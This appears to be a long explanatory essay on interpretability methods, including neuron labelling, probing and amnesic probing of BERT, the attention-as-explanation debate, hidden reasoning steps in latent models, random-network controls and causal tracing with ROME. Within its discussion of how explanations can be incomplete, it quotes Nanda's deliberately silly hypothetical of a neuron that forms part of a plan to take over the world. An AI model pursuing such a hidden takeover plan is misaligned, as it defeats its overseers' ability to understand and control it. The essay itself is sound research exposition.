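Checking every level doesn't help if the collection itself is too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using a language model that Google released in 2018. They listed the sentences in one collection of text that most activated a neuron and saw a single, simple theme. In another collection, they saw a different theme for the same neuron. Combinations of neurons gave the same result, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

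They traced the illusion partly to the way sentences from each collection cluster in their own region of BERT's activations. Write a sentence's activations as c + δ, where c is the centre of its collection and δ is the sentence's departure from that centre. Along a direction w the sentence scores

w·(c + δ) = w·c + w·δ

Within one collection, w·c is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on w·δ. If sentences in news articles vary along w mainly by whether they mention sport, the top sentences will be about sport. Sentences in novels may vary along w for another reason. A researcher who reads only one collection can therefore mistake a pattern specific to it for the neuron's meaning, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets.

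Neuroscientists face the same temptation. Binxu Wang, quoted in Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be a trap, because human researchers chose the pictures. People also find themes very easily. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in which individual neurons in image networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. (Networks with random weights provide a related control, which comes up again with probes.)

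### Scoring a description

A researcher can test a neuron's label by using it to predict how active the neuron will be on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activate a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, along with the neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. A second run of GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.

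The score is the correlation r between the guesses and the true activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A straight-line fit to the guesses accounts for a share r² of the variation in the true activations, so an r of about 0.71 accounts for half of it.

In the toy refusal network, unit B has no influence on the decision, but a description of it can still get a perfect score. B's activation is 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. Given the description "active on harmful requests", a simulator might guess 10 and 0. These guesses are wrong, but they rise and fall with the real activations, so the score is 1. Unit A, which controls the decision, would also score 1 with the same description. The score doesn't distinguish the two units because the procedure never alters the neuron.

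Researchers can also do the reverse, changing a neuron and observing the output. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. This directly measures each neuron's effect on the output, but only for one question, and it doesn't show what normally activates any of those neurons.

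### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's larger claim is that most neurons in language models are readable, and the evidence for it comes from audits. News reports often set the results side by side:

| Model and year | What the researchers examined | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description accounted for over half the variation in activation | 1.7% (5,203 neurons) |
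| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

Chance matters little in the middle row, because a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either side of 70%. The differences in the third column matter more. A neuron for cats and cars could pass the 2023 test, since "cat faces and car fronts" might predict its activations very well, and still fail the 2026 test for having two meanings. A neuron with a single subtle meaning would fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 couldn't put that meaning into words. The 1.7% therefore measures how well one automated method worked, not how many neurons have one meaning. Mowshowitz also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

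The Qwen figure also differs in its unit, the pole, which is one side of a neuron's activity (either its positive or its negative activations). A neuron that is positive for recipes and negative for tax law counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two sides of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons are clean on both sides (0.9 × 0.9), and even in those the two sides may be unrelated. Of the remaining poles, Cammarata classified about 7% as having two related functions and 2% to 4% as not yet understood, and described the audit as preliminary. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL rows at least keeps the model fixed, and better tools and the easier test probably both contributed a good deal to the rise there.

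Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and several of the examples still look polysemantic. This is a fair criticism. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. If one meaning can be that elaborate, an auditor has a lot of freedom to join two meanings into one. A count by people who had not seen the theory, using a rule fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

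Nanda also worries that explanations could be incomplete even if every label were right. Hindustan Times gives Nanda's deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The label "pointed objects" would be correct, but someone reading it would not learn about the plan.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If "at once" means on the same input, this does not decide between the theories, because superposition also works best when features that share a neuron seldom occur together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's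 computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used the neurons to trace causal circuits. That is a good practical reason to work with neurons, though a circuit can consist of few neurons without each having a single meaning. Opinion is not settled, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats polysemantic neurons as widespread and builds its description method around them.

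### Removing the neurons with clear names

Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested in 2018 whether neurons with clear names matter more than the others. They measured how far each neuron in an image classifier favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then deleted neurons and measured how performance changed. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reported that deleting "cat neurons" and similar neurons did not change performance by much. Highly selective neurons were no more important than confusing ones.

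This is good evidence that a clear label is not a sign of importance, but weaker evidence that selective neurons have no function. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and a neuron matters to only one of them, deleting it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network never recognises that class again. Bolei Zhou and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2018: removing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but sharply reduced accuracy on particular classes. Redundancy can also hide a neuron's role when neurons are removed one at a time. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos's result for single neurons, but when they removed many neurons together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

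Morcos and Leavitt point out that ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn class-selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with it. They therefore trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and some did better. Training apparently often produces class selectivity, but image classifiers can largely do without it.

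Results for other networks are mixed. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest removed a famous "sentiment neuron" from a language model and found little effect on how well the model judged sentiment. David Bau and colleagues found sets of units in image generators that they could manipulate to control whether windows or people appear in the picture. Morcos and Leavitt consider Bau's study an example to follow because its claim is about what the units do.

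They also suggest how to write a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. "Selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to refute. A strong version predicts that removing a neuron will hurt performance on inputs that contain its feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is, and contrasts this with the rival prediction that removing a direction spread across many neurons will hurt more.

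The V reading of 4e:55 predicts that setting the neuron to zero will weaken the network's recognition of bullet trains and pool tables as well as cats and cars, but not of dobermanns. If only recognition of cats and cars weakened, the old label would better describe what the neuron does, whatever shape activates it. If recognition didn't weaken at all, other neurons that detect similar shapes might be compensating for its loss, and the experimenter would have to remove all of these neurons together.

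## Grammar in BERT and hidden reasoning steps: information present but unused

Naming 4e:55 meant starting from a neuron and looking for the property it tracks. Researchers who study language models have often started from a property instead, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read it off a layer's activations. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present. When researchers began removing information to test whether the network used it, they found that removing some easily read properties made no difference.

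### Training a probe for part of speech

Google trained BERT to fill in missing words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties it relies on when it predicts words, and began with ordinary probes. For part of speech, they took English text in which every word already had one of 12 tags, such as noun, verb or determiner. They ran the text through BERT without changing its weights and recorded the last layer's activation h for each word, a list of 768 numbers. The probe has its own list of 768 weights wₖ and a constant bₖ for each tag k, and computes the score

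sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

The probe predicts the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts wₖ and bₖ until the predictions match the correct tags as well as possible. When tested on other words, the probe tagged 92.3% of them correctly. Always predicting the most common tag would have got 31.8% right.

Some of that accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word a meaningless tag, the same at every occurrence, and found that probes often predicted these tags well too. If an activation identifies the word, the probe can memorise the tag that goes with it. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can also recover properties that a model never needed for its training task.

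### Removing part of speech from BERT

Amnesic probing removes the property and measures what happens to BERT's predictions. The removal works by projection. For a single direction w of length 1, the projected activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

so that w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0. The projected activation has no component along w, and a probe that relied on w can no longer tell one word from another. A part-of-speech probe has 12 such directions, and the researchers remove all 12 at once. A new probe trained on what remains may still beat guessing by using other directions, so they remove its directions too, and continue until the best new probe scores within one percentage point of always giving the commonest tag. For part of speech this took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions. They then passed the remaining activation to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted correct words.

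Deleting 264 directions could hurt predictions whatever those directions contain. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for six properties, in percent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Words right, intact | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
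| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

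Removing the 12-tag version of part of speech cost 32 points, against about 4 for random directions. This is good evidence that the word-prediction layer uses the removed directions. But these directions might also contain something that merely goes along with part of speech, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check, the researchers gave the correct tag back as 32 extra numbers and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the tag was enough to make up for the damage. (Adding the tag and retraining gains 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.)

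Information about phrase boundaries behaves like unit B in the toy refusal network. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing this information makes word prediction very slightly better. Earlier layers may still use it, and removing it from the middle layers instead did make predictions of hidden words somewhat worse.

The drop from 94.1% to 7.1% for grammatical role is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions caused almost as large a drop.

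Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removing the property (rank correlation about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). The paper prints the correlation as 8.5, apparently multiplied by 100, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary rows are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because one clear case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use is enough to show that readable information isn't always used.

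In all of these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.0%. Removing part-of-speech information lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". One would expect this pattern if BERT no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the gap, so it makes the causal account more convincing than the overall drop alone does.

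A property can matter most in layers where it is not easiest to read. When the word is visible, a probe identifies its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information does the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the word is hidden, removing it matters most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes identify part of speech accurately only in the last few layers.

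Projection removes only what a linear probe can detect. Information in a more complicated form remains, and later layers can make it linearly detectable again. After some removals from early layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy. Elazar and colleagues therefore say they remove only an approximation of the property, and advise caution about causal conclusions.

### The dispute over attention weights

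The network computes an attention weight for each word, so probes seem unnecessary. By the late 2010s, researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over a text and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that practice.

Most of their networks were of an older design than the transformer. The network reads a text in both directions and produces a state hₜ for each word t. Attention assigns each state a weight αₜ, and the probability that a film review is positive is

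ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ))

where θ is a fixed list of weights and σ turns a score into a probability. The score is a weighted average of what the individual states would score alone. If the states differ a great deal, the choice of weights matters, and if they all have the same score, it doesn't matter at all.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with deletion. The gradient and deletion generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention.

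They then changed the attention weights while keeping every state hₜ fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01, and found very different ones for many texts. In one review, this moved the attention from "waste" to "was" while the probability stayed at 0.01. In the formula, a score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01, so if the states for "waste" and "was" both score −4.6, any division of the weight between them gives the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of cause, because a network that reads in both directions can put information about "waste" into the state for "was". A simpler network that processed each word separately supported their suspicion, since its attention and gradients had a correlation of about 0.65 on the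 same reviews.

One exception was the task of deciding from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. When the network's answer was yes, changing the attention changed the answer, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify diabetes and the network needs to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had made the test too easy. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep one output number steady, and it started over for each review. The trained attention mechanism didn't produce the resulting weights, so nobody had shown that a working model would. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

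They proposed stricter tests. In one, they trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. On two news-sorting tasks, these networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. On one of the tasks, their F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the ordinary network. If a task doesn't need attention, shuffling the weights reveals little. In another test, they trained an entire second model to match the first model's predictions with different attention. This worked, but on film reviews the weights could not differ from the originals as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions.

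Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the trained attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with weights from the second model. The trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But, like a good probe score, this result doesn't show how far the original prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that, given their own results, anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a prediction should be cautious.

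Grimsley's general doubts about intervening on networks grew out of this dispute. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argued that nobody can change attention weights surgically, because attention is the last stage of a larger system and takes its input from all the earlier layers. To illustrate, they drew a system in which D affects H only through other variables, and argued that nobody can hold those variables fixed and still change H.

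But Woodward's conditions don't require that, because variables on the route from cause to effect are supposed to change. Jain and Wallace did keep the causes on other routes fixed, since every hₜ stayed the same and the weights affect the output only through the sum. Grimsley and colleagues would have had a stronger case if they had objected only that the weights must sum to 1, so nobody can raise the weight on "was" without lowering another. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a whole set of weights, not of attention to one word. The network might also never produce the new weights itself, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged.

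After the dispute, attention heat maps kept a modest role in helping researchers choose which words to test. For the film review, the claim that the network answered "negative" *because* it attended to "waste" failed a direct test. Testing whether "waste" matters requires a different experiment, such as deleting the word.

### Hidden reasoning steps

The same question came up in 2026 about latent reasoning models. Many language models solve a problem by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A latent reasoning model replaces some or all of these with hidden steps, called latent thoughts. At each hidden step, the model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

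Researchers had reported readable patterns in these hidden steps. In the model Coconut, the early steps seemed to keep several routes through a graph open, and later steps narrowed them to those that led to the target. In CODI, another model, the steps seemed to store intermediate results in arithmetic. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small and compared them with controls. One control, the pause model, was trained on the same sequence of lessons as Coconut but used learned filler tokens in place of the hidden steps, so it had no feedback. Another kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up the order of its lessons.

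The pause model showed the same search pattern as Coconut, although it lacked the feedback that was supposed to produce that pattern. The model with mixed-up lessons had the feedback but showed the reverse pattern, with its focus on the right nodes declining over time. In arithmetic, the pause model's filler positions matched correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's hidden steps did. The original observations were accurate, but they didn't support the mechanism researchers had inferred from them.

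Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps (or the filler tokens) at test time and measured accuracy in percent:

| Model | Graph problems, intact | Graph problems, steps removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed lessons | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

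On graph problems, Coconut's hidden steps contained a readable search pattern, but its accuracy hardly depended on those steps. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without them. The model trained with mixed lessons did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps.

A model may solve a problem another way when its hidden steps are missing, so the researchers also ran each model on a different problem and copied in the hidden steps from the original one to see whether the original answer returned. On graph problems, the copied steps restored none of the original behaviour. In arithmetic, copying all the steps at once restored much of it in Coconut, its mixed-lesson version and CODI.

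A third intervention looked for the influential part of each step. The researchers calculated which directions in the activation had the most effect on the model's error, and multiplied the component along those directions by a factor α:

h ← h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

Here BBᵀh is the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. Setting α to 0 deletes this part. This is the same projection as in amnesic probing, except that the directions are chosen by their effect on the answer instead of by a grammatical label. In arithmetic, deleting the chosen directions lowered every model's accuracy, while deleting an equal number of random directions had no effect. On graph problems, deletion had little effect, but very large values of α changed many answers in Coconut and the pause model, far more than the same increase along random directions.

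Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of hidden steps is a matter of degree. The arithmetic results support this well. The amplification results are less persuasive, because amplifying a component to 50 or 100 times its normal size puts the model in a state that no real problem produces, so they show that the directions can change an answer but not that they normally do.

CODI's regular alternation across steps in arithmetic, part of the evidence for a scratchpad, disappeared when the experiments were repeated on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Removing the hidden steps still cut that model's accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. The expected pattern is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a model needs its hidden steps, since Coconut can also show it on graph problems without needing them. Both base models are small by 2026 standards, and each trained model used only six hidden steps.

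### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 independent places contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

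Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a more serious form of the same problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They ran film-review sentences through a random copy of BERT and found components of its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations but not the probe's success, because that success isn't just luck. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so sentences containing "awful" differ from sentences containing "great", and the probe learns the difference from its labelled examples.

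They list similar results for other methods, including the heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random transformers. Causal methods are also vulnerable, since researchers have found circuits in small random networks, and Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction can match algorithms to random networks. Changing an activation in a random network does change its output, so the measured effects of these interventions are real, but the researcher's description of them is mistaken.

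Méloux and colleagues think the deepest cause is a lack of identifiability, meaning the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. This affects predictive methods such as probes because many different models can fit the same data. It affects causal methods because a network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, as in the toy network that refused when either unit was high.

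Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers choose the questions the explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

over questions q drawn from a stated distribution, where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For the part-of-speech probe, a question is which tag goes with a given activation, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D is 1 for a wrong tag and 0 for a right one. L is then the probe's error rate, about 8%. "Which word would BERT predict if this information were missing?" is a different question, and a low error on the first gives no guarantee about the second. Writing the questions down makes it harder to slide from one to the other. Researchers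 should then report how uncertain the estimate is, and compare it with what the same method finds under explicit alternatives.

For a probe, the comparison with random networks would go as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real BERT and record its accuracy T on held-out words.
2. Build B networks with BERT's architecture and new random weights.
3. Run the same text through each one, train a new probe on its activations in the same way, and record the accuracies T₁ to T_B.
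4. Count how many of these are at least as high as T, and calculate p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe scores 90% on BERT and between 70% and 80% on 20 random networks, with an average of 75%. None of the random networks reaches 90%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If two had reached it, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14, and the probe's success would no longer be good evidence that BERT had learned anything about grammar. Comparing against random networks also shrinks the effect, from 58 points above a guesser who is right 32% of the time to 15 points above the random networks' average.

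Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT. For sentiment, probes on every layer comfortably beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did, and by smaller margins than the usual comparison suggests. Other baselines can test different things. Keeping the trained word encodings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would fit any labels at all.

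The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. A probe that passes shows that training made the property easier to read, but BERT could still ignore that property, such as phrase boundaries, when predicting words. BERT might also use a property whose probe fails, because it might rely on the same differences between words that the random copies preserve by accident.

An untrained BERT would add little as a control for the word-prediction results. It chooses among about 30,000 tokens and gets almost no words right, so removing part-of-speech information could barely lower its accuracy. Random networks are a more important check when a researcher searches many possible circuits or algorithms and reports the best fit, because a wide enough search can find a good fit even in a network that has learned nothing.

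## Where a model keeps a fact: activation patching and its limits

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must have stored the fact somewhere in its weights. A probe might detect "Paris" in many of its layers, but that wouldn't show which layers the answer depends on, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as it did with phrase boundaries in BERT. Activation patching tests this dependence more directly. The researcher copies an activation from a run in which the model answers correctly into a run in which it doesn't, and checks whether this restores the correct answer.

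In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used this method to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and they rewrote individual facts by editing one of those MLPs.

### Three runs and three effects

Meng and colleagues ran the model three times for each fact. With the Eiffel Tower as the example (one of theirs was the Space Needle in Seattle), the procedure, called causal tracing, goes as follows:

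1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt. The researcher saves every activation and records the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial encodings of the tokens in "The Eiffel Tower". The model can still read "is in" but can hardly tell what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the patched run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its saved clean value. Everything after that point runs as usual.

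If the probability of "Paris" recovers in the patched run, the restored activation carries information about the tower that later layers can use. Repeating the patched run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring an activation raises that probability.

The mathematics comes from causal mediation analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) had already applied it to language models. In medicine, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin. If the aspirin affects the disease too, it is a mediator of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%.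 They then measured how much of such changes passed through individual neurons and heads. In GPT-2 small, on a related pronoun task, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

For facts, let P(s, h) be the probability of "Paris" when the subject s and the activation h each have their clean or corrupted values. Then

total effect = P(clean, clean) − P(corrupted, corrupted)

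indirect effect = P(corrupted, clean) − P(corrupted, corrupted)

direct effect = P(clean, corrupted) − P(corrupted, corrupted)

The indirect effect is what restoring h achieves alone. The direct effect is what the clean subject achieves by every route that avoids h. (Vig and colleagues divided each change by its starting value, while Meng and colleagues used plain differences.) Suppose the probabilities are:

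| Subject | Activation h | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.10 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.45 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.60 |

The total effect is 0.70, the indirect effect 0.35 and the direct effect 0.50. Restoring h recovers half of what the noise destroyed. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.85, more than the total, because h and the other routes partly duplicate each other. In a non-linear network the two effects need not add up to the total, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they roughly did for gender bias.

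The last row also gives a second measure of h's importance. Corrupting h in an otherwise clean run lowers the score by only 0.20, although restoring it in a corrupted run raises it by 0.35.

### Middle layers as a store of facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, almost half the total. Activations in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there.

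They next asked whether attention or the MLPs produced the effect at the subject. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLPs gained up to 6.6 points and restoring attention gained up to 1.6. They also restored an early activation while freezing the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. The early activation lost its effect, which suggests that it works through those MLPs. Freezing attention did not have a similar effect.

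They explained these results with a simple story. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the middle MLPs respond to the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

To test the story, they built an editing method called ROME. An MLP's second weight matrix W turns a list of numbers k into an output Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k stands for the subject and the output for its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers found the k* that the model produces for "Space Needle", searched for an output v* that makes it answer "Paris", and replaced W with

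W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarises the inputs that the matrix usually receives, and Λ is the list of numbers that makes W′k* equal v*. Of the matrices that store the new pair, W′ has the smallest squared error on the other stored pairs.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that they had not meant to change, it preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had picked out, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

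### Editing facts where tracing did not find them

If the story is right, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts correctly reproduced by GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

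Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

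These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across these, the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject.

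The result refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows where to edit it. It also weakens Meng and colleagues' argument from editing, because a successful edit at a layer can't confirm that the fact was stored there if edits succeed almost anywhere. The tracing measurements remain valid, as does the finding that, on average, ROME does better at the last subject token than at other tokens.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing on the grounds that it addresses a different question from editing. The question for tracing is which activations carry a fact during a run, and for editing it is where changing the weights best alters the output. A model might normally build up "Paris" around layer 16, while an edit at layer 6 writes "Rome" strongly enough to override it. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any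 middle MLP could store any fact equally well, so they had some reason to expect edits to work in many places. I accept the defence, but it means that the success of ROME no longer counts as evidence of where GPT-2 XL had stored its facts, and the case for the middle layers rests on tracing alone.

### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the first method tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

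Two components, A and B, might be on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted one. In an AND circuit, the model answers "Paris" only if both are on, perhaps because A carries "Eiffel" and B carries "Tower". In an OR circuit, either one is enough, as in the toy network that refused when either unit was high.

| Run | A | B | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | Paris | Paris |
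| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | Another answer | Another answer |
| Clean A copied into the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | Another answer | Paris |
| Corrupted A copied into the clean run | 0 | 1 | Another answer | Paris |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only copies clean activations into the corrupted run, one at a time, will miss both A and B. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who only copies corrupted activations into the clean run, one at a time, will miss both. Real networks can contain OR circuits in the form of backup components, which take over when another component fails.

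The AND case is easy to overlook. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with an example about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. It correctly treats a shift from "Rome" to "Paris" as evidence that the patched activation is sufficient in that prompt. But it also infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, which is wrong if the model needed both the patched activation and another one.

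Showing that an activation is sufficient also reveals little about where the computation began. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's output in the clean run, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. The activation that Meng and colleagues restored at layer 15 likewise contains whatever the earlier layers had computed about the subject. Its large effect means that the information is present by layer 15, but the weights that supplied it could be in any layer up to that point.

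### How the set-up changes the map

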